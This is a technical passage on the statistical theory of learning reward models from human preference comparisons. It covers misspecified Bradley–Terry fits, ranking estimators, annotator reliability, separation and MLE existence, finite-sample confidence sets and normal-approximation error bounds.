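Suppose people notice which of two answers is better but not by how much. Half of the pairs have a feature difference of 1 and half have a difference of 2, and people choose the better answer 70% of the time in both cases. A linear Bradley–Terry model predicts that they choose it more often in the second group, so no θ fits both groups. The MLE still converges, to the θ with the lowest expected loss. That θ is about 0.515, which predicts 63% for the first group and 74% for the second.

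The error around this best-fitting value θ* is also asymptotically normal, but with a different covariance:

√n · (θ̂ − θ*) → N(0, A⁻¹ G A⁻¹).

G is the covariance of one comparison's gradient. Statisticians call A⁻¹GA⁻¹ the sandwich formula because G sits between two copies of A⁻¹. When the model is correct, G and A both equal the Fisher information I, and the formula reduces to I⁻¹. In the 70% example, the sandwich formula gives a standard error only 2.5% larger than the Fisher information does.

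The interval describes θ*, the best fit to the mixture of pairs that the developer collected, and a correct standard error doesn't make θ* a true reward. If all the pairs had a feature difference of 1, the MLE would converge to 0.85, and if all had a difference of 2, it would converge to 0.42.

### Rankings of K answers

The sandwich formula matters much more when judgments depend on each other, as they do in rankings. Annotators often rank several answers to a prompt instead of comparing two. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of the K answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to e^reward.

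There are two common ways to fit rewards to rankings. The full-ranking MLE maximises the Plackett–Luce likelihood. The Starling models, two early RLHF-trained language models, used this loss, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking of K responses into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted the Bradley–Terry model as if the pairs were separate comparisons.

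Zhu and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound for each. With n rankings and λ = 0, the bounds are

full ranking: C · (K²/κ₁) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n), with κ₁ = e^(−4LB);

split pairs: C · (1/κ₂) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n), with κ₂ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)).

The K² comes from a factor of K⁴ under the square root. For K = 4, LB = 1 and the same C in both bounds, the bound for the full-ranking MLE is 92 times as large. If we compared the methods by these bounds, the full-ranking MLE would appear to need about 8,400 times as many rankings.

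The asymptotic variances point the other way. Both estimators have a normal limit centred on the true parameter. The full-ranking MLE has covariance I⁻¹, the smallest available to a well-behaved estimator in the limit, while the split estimator has a larger sandwich covariance. (The published formula for I is too large by a factor of two. At K = 2 the two methods are identical, yet the printed covariances differ.)

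The covariances are easy to work out when all K answers have the same true reward. In that case, one ranking is equivalent to 2(K − H) independent pairwise comparisons for the full-ranking MLE, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, and to 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) for the split estimator. The last column shows how often, in the limit, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value if the developer splits the rankings and treats the pairs as independent.

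| K | Pairs in a ranking | Worth to full-ranking MLE | Worth to split estimator | Interval coverage if pairs are treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 87% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 72% |

The split estimator needs 6% more rankings at K = 4 and 14% more at K = 9, and never more than a third more in this setting. This increase is modest and very different from what the finite-sample bounds suggest. The bound for the full-ranking MLE even grows with K, although ranking more answers gives the estimator more information.

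An upper bound can be large because the error is large or because the proof is loose, so a larger upper bound doesn't show that an estimator is worse. Showing that requires a lower bound on its error, such as the one Shi and colleagues proved for DPO, or an exact limit like this one. Zhu and colleagues say their analysis of the full-ranking MLE is probably loose, but they consider it good enough for small K, since people struggle to rank more than about seven options.

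Their simulations used three features and between 10 and 500 rankings of K = 4 or K = 9 answers. The full-ranking MLE had the smaller estimation error, by a wider margin at K = 9. They didn't measure interval coverage.

The full-ranking MLE's efficiency advantage over the split estimator depends on people ranking as Plackett and Luce assumed. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that splitting a ranking keeps the data but discards its joint structure. The full-ranking MLE uses that structure, which can bias its estimates if the model describes the structure incorrectly. Suppose annotators work from the bottom, repeatedly removing one of the remaining answers as the worst, with probability proportional to e^(−reward). Each pair still follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the split estimator converges to the true rewards, but the full-ranking MLE generally doesn't. With three answers,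 one of which has a reward 0.69 above the other two, the full-ranking MLE converges to a difference of 0.66, so the split estimator would be more accurate with enough data.

### Annotators who differ in reliability

Liu and colleagues' survey describes a standard way to quantify uncertainty about rewards, which is to fit the model, estimate the covariance from the data, and use the normal limit for intervals and tests. They review this theory but report no simulations or interval coverage of their own. They also list complications the theory leaves out: developers may choose new comparisons based on earlier answers, prompts can be very unevenly distributed, and annotators differ from each other. They consider finding methods that stay valid under these complications largely an open problem.

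Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, take on the differences between annotators. They multiply the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a reliability score, which is a linear function of the annotator's characteristics, such as age or education. A score near zero means that the annotator chooses almost at random, and a negative score means a tendency to prefer the worse answer. All annotators share the same underlying rewards. (What happens when they want different things is a separate problem.)

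Estimating reliability costs information about the rewards. Write θ for the reward parameters and γ for the reliability parameters, and divide the Fisher information into blocks accordingly. The information left for θ is

I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ.

The subtracted term is never negative, so intervals for rewards are at least as wide as they would be if reliability were known. The likelihood is no longer concave in θ and γ together, so the method alternates small gradient steps on each. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that the resulting estimate has the same normal limit as the MLE if the number of steps grows fast enough with n. They assume linear rewards, a fixed number of parameters, independent comparisons and limited interaction between the two sets of parameters. The algorithm must also start close enough to the true parameters, which a developer can't check.

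Their simulations had three reward parameters and two reliability parameters, and measured how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true values over 2,000 trials at each sample size.

| Comparisons | Coverage for parameters | Average interval length for parameters | Coverage for rewards (four test points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95.8% | 2.55 | 91.7% to 94.3% |
| 400 | 94.8% | 1.64 | 92.2% to 92.3% |
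| 600 | 95.2% | 1.26 | 94.9% to 95.3% |

With 2,000 trials, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so the shortfall for rewards at 400 comparisons is small but real. The intervals are also long relative to the true parameters, which lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Even at 600 comparisons, the average interval is more than twice as long as the largest parameter. Tripling the sample should shorten intervals by 42% once the asymptotic approximation is accurate, but going from 200 to 600 comparisons shortened them by 50%, which suggests that the variance estimates had not yet stabilized at 200.

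These results cover five parameters with 40 to 120 comparisons per parameter. The application to language models used 2,048 features and about 34,000 training comparisons from PRISM, or roughly 16 comparisons per parameter. Liu, Lu and Sun couldn't measure coverage in that application because the true rewards are unknown. The comparisons also weren't independent, because they came from scores that each annotator gave to several answers per prompt. This creates the same dependence as splitting a ranking. The published interval for the effect of being aged 55 to 64 on reliability is 0.277 to 0.289, which looks far too precise for a sample of 1,500 people.

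Their interval for a reward difference also wrongly treats the errors in the two estimated rewards as independent. They add the two variances on the grounds that answers from two different language models are independent. But both estimates use the same θ̂, so the errors are correlated even when the answers come from different models. The correct variance is the one given earlier, zᵀ Î⁻¹ z / n, with the reliability-adjusted information in place of Î. When the two answers have similar features, most of the error cancels and the published interval is too wide. When their features point in opposite directions, the interval can be too narrow by a factor of up to √2, which would reduce its coverage to 83%.

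In one published example, two film reviews have estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.14 to 1.18. If the two rewards had equal variances and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the correct half-width would be 0.37 instead of 1.16. Liu, Lu and Sun applied such intervals to answers from two models on 805 prompts, counting an interval that contains zero as a tie and a tie as half a win. The win rate was 50.4%, with six more wins than losses. They present this as an illustration and draw no conclusion about which model is better.

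They also used their intervals for pessimism, picking from up to 128 answers to a prompt the one with the highest lower limit instead of the highest estimated reward. The pessimistic choice scored higher under a separate reward model in 17 of 20 settings, with gains of 0.7% to 2.2% for the basic version of the method. The penalty depends on the uncertainty of each answer's reward by itself, a weakness that Zhu and colleagues avoid with their reference vector v.

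### Reducing variance under a wrong model

Asymptotic variance can also guide the design of a better estimator. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, start from the fact that developers usually know the model that generated the compared answers and can therefore sample as many new pairs from it as they like, though without human judgments.

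Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), first trains a flexible auxiliary model to predict preferences, then fits the simpler reward model with a corrected loss. For each judged pair, the corrected loss is the usual loss, minus the expected loss on that pair under the auxiliary model, plus the average of that expected loss over newly sampled pairs. If the new pairs come from the right distribution, the two corrections cancel on average and leave the target θ* unchanged.

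The correction removes noise that exists only when the reward model is wrong. If the model is correct, the expected gradient at the true parameter is zero for every pair, but if it is wrong, the expected gradient is zero only on average over pairs, so the estimate also depends on which pairs are in the sample. This dependence accounts for only 1% of the variance in the 70% example, and the correction would help more where the model fits worse.

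Ye and colleagues prove that the reduction in covariance equals a positive semidefinite matrix divided by n, plus two remainder terms. Up to factors that depend on the curvature of the loss, one remainder is of order (d/n)^(3/2) and the other is the squared error of the auxiliary model divided by n. They call this a finite-sample result, but they don't specify the constants in the remainders, so it guarantees an improvement only when both remainders are small. Ignoring constants, the first remainder falls below 1/n only when n exceeds d³, which is about 8.6 billion comparisons for 2,048 parameters. The second shrinks faster than 1/n only if the auxiliary model's error goes to zero. VRPO has no asymptotic advantage if the reward model is correct.

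VRPO is also doubly robust. When the reward model is correct, the estimator converges to the true parameter if either the auxiliary model or the assumed distribution of answers is right. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) obtain a similar guarantee in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* for a method that optimises preferences directly. According to the 2026 survey, the loss from estimation in that method depends on the product of two errors, so two errors of 10% would contribute on the order of 1%.

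To test VRPO, Ye and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews, using 25,000 prompts and preferences simulated from a sentiment classifier. The expected reward was around 0.95 out of 1 when the auxiliary model and the answer distribution were both correct, between 0.8 and 0.95 when only one was, and below 0.8 when neither was. On Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, a GPT model rated VRPO's answers above DPO's 78% to 81% of the time. VRPO's advantage was smaller on a summarisation task where the assumed answer distribution was wrong.

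These experiments measure the quality of the trained policies. They don't report the variance of the estimated parameters, which the theorem concerns, or the coverage of any interval. The improvement over DPO is consistent with lower variance but doesn't show that lower variance caused it. The best evidence that lower variance matters is a comparison with the method VRPO was built on, a version of DPO with a different loss function. The judge preferred VRPO to this version 81% to 84% of the time, so the change of loss function can't explain the gain.

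## When does the normal approximation fail for preference data?

Suppose 100 independent annotators compare answers A and B, and all 100 prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the likelihood of this result is σ(r)¹⁰⁰, where r is the difference in reward, and it keeps rising as r grows. No finite r maximises it, so the MLE doesn't exist. The normal interval doesn't exist either, because its formula divides by the estimated information p̂(1 − p̂), which is zero when p̂ = 1. If the true difference is 6, there is a 78% chance that all 100 annotators prefer the better answer. Hoeffding's inequality still gives a bound in this case. With 95% confidence, at least 86% of the population prefers A, so r is at least 1.85.

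### Separation

With many features, the MLE can diverge even when annotators disagree about individual pairs. Let xᵢ be the winner's features minus the loser's in comparison i. The dataset is separated if some nonzero θ satisfies θᵀxᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, meaning it never scores a loser above the winner. Scaling up such a θ never makes an observed judgment less probable, and it makes every judgment with θᵀxᵢ > 0 more probable. If no such θ exists, every nonzero θ scores at least one loser above the winner, so the likelihood falls to zero as θ grows in any direction, and the MLE exists.

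The four-answer example of Zhu and colleagues was a case of separation, so the estimate of the first weight went as far as the limit B allowed. Software usually returns finite weights for separated data, but their size depends on a limit, a penalty or when training stopped.

Having many parameters makes separation likely because there are more directions to try. When the judgments are coin flips and the feature differences have a continuous distribution, the probability of separation is exactly

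2^(−(n−1)) · Σ_{k<d} C(n−1, k),

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. With 10 features this is 50% for 20 comparisons and 3% for 30. The probability is always one half at n = 2d, and the change around that point becomes more abrupt as d grows. A reward model with 4,096 weights can therefore fit about 8,000 random judgments perfectly.

Strong preferences are the other cause, because they make upsets rare (judgments in which the answer with the lower true reward wins). Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2026), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, show that the two causes reinforce each other. When n is well above both d and the signal strength B but well below their product, the data usually contain some upsets, so the true parameter doesn't separate the data. Some other θ does, because the upsets are few enough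 to fit using the d dimensions.

### How many comparisons are enough?

The main theorem of Chardon and colleagues assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the feature differences are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. B is then the standard deviation of the reward difference between two compared answers (they set B to e ≈ 2.7 if it is smaller). If n is at least a constant times

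B · (d + log(1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the MLE exists and its excess risk is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n. If n is below a smaller constant times the same quantity, the probability that the MLE exists is at most 1 − δ. This second half needs at least 70 features and δ no larger than 1/e.

The excess risk is the MLE's average log loss on a new comparison minus that of the true parameter. In the classical limit, 2n times the excess risk follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The upper quantiles of this distribution are of order d + log(1/δ), so the finite-sample bound has the asymptotic rate, without any factor of B. Up to constants, a sample large enough for the MLE to exist reliably is also large enough for its predictions to reach their asymptotic accuracy.

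Ostrovskii and Bach (2018), in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*, asked how large a sample must be before the asymptotic rate applies. Chardon and colleagues calculate that, for Gaussian features, those earlier results require n of order B⁸d, ignoring logarithmic factors. At B = 4, that is 65,536d instead of 4d.

The 2023 bound of Zhu and colleagues gets exponentially worse as B grows, and this one doesn't, because Gaussian features always produce some close calls. A reward difference with standard deviation B falls between −1 and 1 with probability about 0.8/B, however strong preferences are on average. These comparisons supply most of the information, so in most directions the information shrinks only like 1/B. Information about the length of θ shrinks faster, like 1/B³, because two answers in a close call differ little along θ itself. The resulting errors,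 up to constants, are

direction of θ: √((d + log(1/δ)) / (Bn));

length of θ: √(B³(d + log(1/δ)) / n).

Stronger preferences therefore make it easier to learn which answers are better, but harder to learn how much better they are. For the direction, the normal approximation can even overestimate how many comparisons are needed. It suggests that an error of ε takes on the order of d/ε² comparisons. Hsu and Mazumdar (2024) prove in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* that, up to logarithmic factors, the best estimator needs d/(Bε²) when B is between 1 and 1/ε, and only d/ε when B is larger. Halving the error then takes twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

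### Other features and wrong models

Chardon and colleagues prove nearly the same guarantee for non-Gaussian features, with an extra factor of log⁴B, under three conditions. Feature differences must not have heavy tails, and reward differences must not concentrate too much near zero. The third condition, which is new, requires enough comparisons with reward differences near zero, and the features in those comparisons must vary in every direction other than that of θ₀. Without that variation, the informative comparisons can't distinguish θ₀ from some nearby parameters. This third condition is necessary up to logarithmic factors. Log-concave distributions, including the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a cube, satisfy all three.

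When features take only two values, the required sample size can grow exponentially in B. Suppose that every feature difference is +1 or −1 with equal probability and that the reward depends on a single feature. Every comparison then has a reward difference of exactly B, so none is close, and the lower-reward response wins with probability below e^(−B). The MLE doesn't exist unless this happens at least once, so if n is at most 0.1e^B, the MLE exists at most 10% of the time. At B = 10, this covers every dataset of up to 2,200 comparisons, even if d is small. If the same B is spread evenly over all d features, a guarantee like the one for Gaussian features holds for B up to the order of √d. Beyond that, the required sample size is again exponential.

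This could happen to a reward model if one yes-or-no attribute, such as whether an answer is in the language of the question, determined nearly every comparison between answers that differed on it. Whether the last-layer features of a language model meet the third condition is an empirical question. Chardon and colleagues study logistic regression in general and use no preference data.

They also cover misspecification, where θ* is the best-fitting parameter instead of a true one. Leaving out log⁴B, the requirements become

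n of order B · (d + B log(1/δ)), with excess risk of order (d + B log(1/δ))/n.

Only the δ term has grown, by a factor of B, and a Gaussian example proves that this growth is unavoidable. It occurs because a best fit of length B can arise either from many upsets in close calls, as under a correct model, or from a few upsets in lopsided comparisons. In the second case, upsets can be as rare as 1/B² instead of 1/B, so a sample is more likely to contain none and be separated.

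For a reward model with 4,096 parameters, the change raises the sum in brackets by only 3% at B = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶. With 10 parameters, it multiplies the sum by 6. A wrong model therefore increases the sum most when there are few parameters and the failure probability is very small.

### A sharp limit and a loose bound

None of these theorems gives usable constants. Asymptotic theory is more useful here when the number of parameters grows with the sample. In 2020, Emmanuel Candès and Pragya Sur assumed Gaussian features and a correct model, held B fixed, and let d and n go to infinity with d/n approaching a constant. They found a function h(B) such that the probability that the MLE exists tends to 1 if the limit of d/n is below h(B) and to 0 if it is above. For pure noise, h is 1/2, which matches the coin-flip formula, and h falls as preferences get stronger.

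With 4,096 features and 20,000 comparisons, d/n is 0.205, and the function of Candès and Sur gives a critical signal strength of about 4.4. At that strength, about 12% of judgments are upsets. If annotators were more consistent than that, the data would almost certainly be separated, even with about five comparisons per parameter. The finite-sample theorem of Chardon and colleagues guarantees separation only when n is at most Bd/200, which here requires a signal strength B of at least 977.

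The limit theorem, though, gives only probabilities of 0 or 1, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the chance of separation is one in a hundred or one in a billion. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada show that once n is well above Bd, this chance falls exponentially in n/B. The theorem also covers only Gaussian features and holds B fixed, so it can't reveal a requirement such as n > e^B, which every growing sample eventually meets. Chardon and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, which seems right. With nearly Gaussian features and hundreds of parameters, the limit is the better guide to whether a fit will exist, but it doesn't give the probability of failure.

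### Rewards on the wrong scale

The MLE can also exist and be systematically wrong. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, determine the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee for θ with Gaussian features, a correct model and B of at least 1. Up to a constant it is

√(Bd/n) + √(B³/n).

The first term comes from the direction and the second from the length. The second term doesn't contain d, unlike the earlier error bound for the length, √(B³d/n). Ignoring logarithms, the new bound for the MLE has the same two terms plus a third, B²d/n. Ignoring constants as well, the third term exceeds the first when n is below B³d.

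Chen and Mazumdar conjecture that the third term is a real bias of the MLE and not a weakness of their proof. Their evidence is that, in the same kind of limit that Candès and Sur used, the MLE overestimates the length of θ by an amount proportional to d/n when d/n is small. The constant of proportionality grows like B² for large B. Simulations agree with this formula, but there is no finite-sample proof yet. For B = 1 the overestimate is about 3.5d/n. With the 2,048 features and 34,000 comparisons of the PRISM application in the previous section, that would make all estimated reward differences about 21% too large. The usual asymptotic theory, with d fixed, leaves out this bias because it takes the estimate to be centred on the truth.

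This bias doesn't change which answer ranks highest, but it makes the predicted preferences overconfident. It also weakens the KL penalty in training, because multiplying every reward by 1.21 has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight τ by 1.21. The policy then drifts further from the starting model than the developer intended. Chen and Mazumdar's optimal estimator avoids the problem by learning the direction from one part of the data and the length along that direction from another, then correcting the bias that the error in the direction causes.

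### When the chi-squared limit breaks down

One can also build a confidence region from the likelihood. Let Λ(θ) be how far the log-likelihood at θ falls below its maximum, or below its upper limit if no maximum exists. Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that 2Λ(θ₀) tends to a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom as n grows with d fixed. The usual 95% region therefore contains every θ for which Λ(θ) is at most half the 95% quantile of that distribution.

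*Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* (Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) shows that when d grows with n, the features are Gaussian and the true parameter is zero, the distribution of 2Λ(θ₀) approaches the chi-squared distribution if and only if d^(3/2)/n tends to zero. If d grows like n^(2/3), the approximation fails even though the number of comparisons per parameter goes to infinity.

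The exponent 3/2 comes from comparing the shift in the mean of 2Λ(θ₀) with the standard deviation. The chi-squared distribution has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The log-likelihood isn't exactly quadratic, and its higher-order terms raise the mean of 2Λ(θ₀) by about d²/(2n). The chi-squared approximation holds only if this shift is small compared with √d, so d^(3/2)/n must be small.

The shift is a negligible 0.005 with 10 features and 10,000 comparisons, but about 64, or one standard deviation, with 2,048 features and 34,000 comparisons. In the second case, a nominal 95% region would contain the true parameter only about 74% of the time, even though the model is correct, the features are Gaussian and there are 16 comparisons per parameter.

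### A confidence set that doesn't need the MLE

Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy replace the chi-squared threshold with a larger one. For n ≥ d, their confidence set contains every θ that satisfies

Λ(θ) ≤ d · log(en/d) + log(1/δ).

The confidence set contains the true parameter θ₀ with probability at least 1 − δ for every choice of features and every θ₀, whether or not the MLE exists. This guarantee requires the judgments to be independent and to follow the Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards.

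The proof is short and uses neither a Taylor expansion nor a minimum slope. It starts by averaging e^Λ(θ₀) over all possible sets of judgments. For a set of judgments y, e^Λ(θ₀) is the highest probability that any θ gives to y, divided by the probability that θ₀ gives to y. The average weights each y by its probability under θ₀, which cancels the denominator. The average is therefore the sum, over all y, of the highest probability that any θ gives to y, and this sum doesn't depend on the true parameter.

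To bound the sum, suppose that for each comparison the annotator draws a random threshold from the logistic distribution and chooses the first answer if its reward advantage exceeds the threshold. This reproduces the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Once the thresholds are fixed, each comparison divides the d-dimensional parameter space in two with a flat boundary. The n boundaries cut the space into at most (en/d)^d regions. Every θ in a region produces the same judgments, so at most (en/d)^d sets of judgments are possible for given thresholds. The highest probability of y under any θ is at most the probability, over the random thresholds, that y is one of these sets. Summing over y gives the expected number of possible sets, so the sum is at most (en/d)^d. By Markov's inequality, e^Λ(θ₀) exceeds (en/d)^d/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives the threshold for Λ(θ₀), which is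 d log(en/d) + log(1/δ).

For one parameter, Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy prove that log(2/δ) suffices, however large n is. In the example of 100 unanimous annotators, the 95% set then contains every reward difference above 3.28, a much better lower limit than the 1.85 from Hoeffding's inequality. The set rightly has no upper limit, because unanimous judgments can't rule out a very large difference. With 60 wins in 100, the set runs from −0.14 to 0.97, close to Hoeffding's interval.

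The set is always convex because the log-likelihood is concave. A developer can therefore use standard convex optimisation to find the largest and smallest reward difference between two answers over the set. The resulting intervals hold for all pairs of answers at once.

### What the larger threshold costs

In this example, d = 10 and n = 10,000. The part of the finite-sample threshold that doesn't depend on δ is 10 · log(1,000e) ≈ 79. The last two columns give the half-width, in standard errors, of the interval for a reward difference when the log-likelihood is close to quadratic.

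| δ | Finite-sample threshold | Chi-squared threshold | Half-width, finite-sample | Half-width, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82 | 9.2 | 12.8 | 4.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 93 | 23 | 13.6 | 6.8 |

At δ = 0.05 the finite-sample threshold is nine times as large as the chi-squared threshold, and the intervals are three times as wide. Matching the width of the chi-squared intervals would take about twelve times as many comparisons, rather than nine, because the finite-sample threshold grows with n. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the finite-sample intervals are twice as wide, and matching the chi-squared width takes between four and five times as many comparisons.

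As δ shrinks, the finite-sample threshold falls relative to the chi-squared threshold because most of it depends on the dimension and not on δ. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 10⁻⁶ adds 11 to the finite-sample threshold, which was already 82, and 14 to the chi-squared threshold, which was only 9.2. The finite-sample set is therefore less conservative relative to the chi-squared set when someone needs very high confidence. The approximation is also hardest to check at such small δ, since observing failures that happen once in a million would take many millions of simulation runs.

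The fixed extra term is unnecessary if the features are Gaussian and θ₀ is zero, since the chi-squared threshold is then accurate at this d and n. But Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy prove that for d ≥ 3 some combinations of features and true parameter require a threshold of order d · log(en/d) + log(1/δ). Their construction gives an example of failure at the same d and n. The reward difference is modeled as a polynomial of degree 9 in a single attribute of the pair, and the attribute has a different value in each comparison. The true polynomial is a constant, 7.8, so each judgment is an upset with probability 0.0004 and the expected number of upsets is four.

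A polynomial of degree 9 can change sign nine times, and fitting an isolated upset takes at most two changes, so any dataset with four or fewer upsets is separated. Λ(θ₀) is 11.8 with one upset and 35 with four, both well above the chi-squared threshold of 9.2. A dataset has between one and four upsets 61% of the time, so the nominal 95% region contains the true parameter at most 39% of the time. Coverage is this low despite 1,000 comparisons per parameter because nearly all of the information is in about four judgments.

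For Gaussian features, Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy also prove a finite-sample bound without the logarithmic factor. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Λ(θ₀) ≤ 4 · 10¹³ · (d + log(5/δ)).

This bound has the same rate as the chi-squared quantile for every true parameter, but it is useless as a confidence set. Its threshold would be smaller than the general one only if log(en/d) exceeded about 4 · 10¹³, so the general bound is better at any attainable sample size, despite its worse rate.

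At the scale of real reward models, even the general set is too large to be very informative. The log-likelihood at θ = 0 is at most n · log 2 below the maximum, so with fewer than about three comparisons per parameter the set always includes θ = 0, where no feature matters. For 2,048 features and 34,000 comparisons, the finite-sample threshold at δ = 0.05 is about 7,800 and the chi-squared threshold is about 1,077. If the features were Gaussian and the true parameter zero, the correct threshold would be about 1,110. The chi-squared threshold would then be only 3% too low, but that would reduce coverage from 95% to 74%. The finite-sample threshold would be seven times as high as necessary. The 3% correction applies only under these assumptions, so with the features of an actual language model, a developer would have to estimate the right correction by simulation.

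## How do sample size and confidence level determine the size of a bound?

Most of the bounds so far are a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n). Developers pay for the n samples and choose the failure probability δ, while the constant depends on the problem and on how loose the inequalities in the proof are.

### Sample size

The average of n independent observations with variance σ² has variance σ²/n, so its typical error is σ/√n. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as much.

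Theorems with a rate of 1/n instead of 1/√n usually bound a different quantity, such as squared error or excess risk. Excess risk shrinks faster than parameter error because the expected log loss is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the parameter raises the loss only in proportion to the error's square. If two answers are equally good and the estimated reward difference is wrong by 0.2, the excess loss is about 0.2²/8 = 0.005; an error of 0.1 gives a quarter of that. An estimator with excess risk of order d/n is therefore no more accurate than one with error of order √(d/n). The fast rate of Wu and colleagues for greedy sampling arises for the same reason.

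The error shrinks more slowly with sample size when observations can be so extreme that their variance is infinite. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) shows that if only the moment of order 1 + α is finite, the best possible error is of order (log(1/δ)/n)^(α/(1+α)). At α = 1/2, halving the error takes eight times as much data.

### Confidence level

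The table compares three ways a bound on the squared error can depend on δ, for d = 100. Each bound is its table entry divided by n, up to a constant, so the last column also gives the increase in data needed to keep the bound the same.

| Form | δ = 0.05 | δ = 10⁻⁶ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| d + log(1/δ) | 103 | 114 | 1.1 times |
| d · log(1/δ) | 300 | 1,382 | 4.6 times |
| d/δ | 2,000 | 100 million | 50,000 times |

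The d/δ form comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes only a finite variance. If each coordinate has variance σ², the squared error of the average has mean dσ²/n, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. This bound can't be improved much for the plain average. Suppose an observation is zero except with probability 10⁻¹⁰, when it is equally likely to be 100,000 or −100,000. Its variance is 1. In a sample of 10,000, a nonzero value appears with probability about one in a million and moves the average by 10. At δ = 10⁻⁶, Chebyshev's inequality gives a limit of exactly 10, while the normal approximation would give 0.049.

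The d + log(1/δ) form requires light tails, meaning that large deviations are about as rare as under a normal distribution. Judgments of 0 or 1 always satisfy this, but unbounded scores and ratios of two policies' probabilities for the same answer may not.

The 10% increase in the table is too low because it leaves out the middle term of d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ), the expression in the explicit inequality. With that term included, reducing the failure probability δ from 0.05 to 10⁻⁶ takes 44% more data at d = 100. The exact quantile of the chi-squared distribution grows by 47%. That is still a small increase for a failure probability 50,000 times lower.

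Developers with heavy-tailed data can get a logarithm too, if they give up the plain average. The median-of-means estimator splits the data into k = 8 log(1/δ) batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each batch average lies within 2σ√(k/n) of the truth with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off only if at least half of the batches are, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of that to e^(−k/8) = δ. The resulting error limit is

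σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n).

In the example above, the median of means has a limit of 0.21, while Chebyshev's limit for the plain average is 10. At δ = 0.05, the limits are 0.098 for the median of means and 0.045 for the plain average. The median of means has the smaller limit only when δ is below about 0.006. Lugosi and Mendelson show that no estimator can improve much on the √(log(1/δ)) dependence at small δ, so the remaining room for improvement is in the constant 32.

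The number of batches depends on δ, so a developer who changes δ gets a different estimate. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (2015) proves that, assuming only a finite variance, no single estimator achieves the logarithmic form over a range of δ. If the third moment is also finite, about √n batches work for every δ down to roughly e^(−c√n), for some constant c. However, when the data are well behaved, an estimator with many batches needs about 57% more observations to match the plain average.

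In d dimensions, a simple version of the batching idea gives the d · log(1/δ) form, because each batch contains only a fraction 1/k of the data. Better estimators achieve d + log(1/δ) assuming only finite variance, but the earlier ones required a search that takes time exponential in d. *Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates in Polynomial Time* (2018) gave the first polynomial-time one. A loose proof can also produce a product of d and a logarithm. For example, bounding each of 100 light-tailed coordinates separately and adding up the failure probabilities gives d · log(2d/δ), which grows by a factor of 2.3 between the two values of δ.

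### Small δ and the normal approximation

The Berry–Esseen theorem for averages has a simple form. For every threshold x, the probability that the standardised average is at most x differs from the normal probability by at most

C · β/√n, where β = E|X − μ|³/σ³.

For a yes-or-no judgment, β is 1 when the split is even and larger when it is uneven. Shevtsova (2011), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen type inequalities*, proved the theorem with C = 0.4748, which guarantees an error below 0.001 for evenly split judgments only when there are at least about 225,000 of them. Shevtsova lowered the constant to 0.4690 in 2013, which reduces the requirement to about 220,000. *The Berry–Esseen constant*, an online table of published results, lists no smaller value.

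The constant in the Berry-Esseen bound cannot be below 0.4097, and whether 0.4097 itself works for every distribution at every n is an open problem. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, proved that it does for every n from 2e^(10¹⁷) onwards. This is formally a finite-sample guarantee, but the threshold has about 43 quadrillion digits, far beyond any real sample size. For yes-or-no judgments, an earlier proof covers every n. For example, if one answer's reward is higher by 3, so that it wins 95% of comparisons, the error of the normal approximation is guaranteed to be below 0.001 from about 3.1 million judgments.

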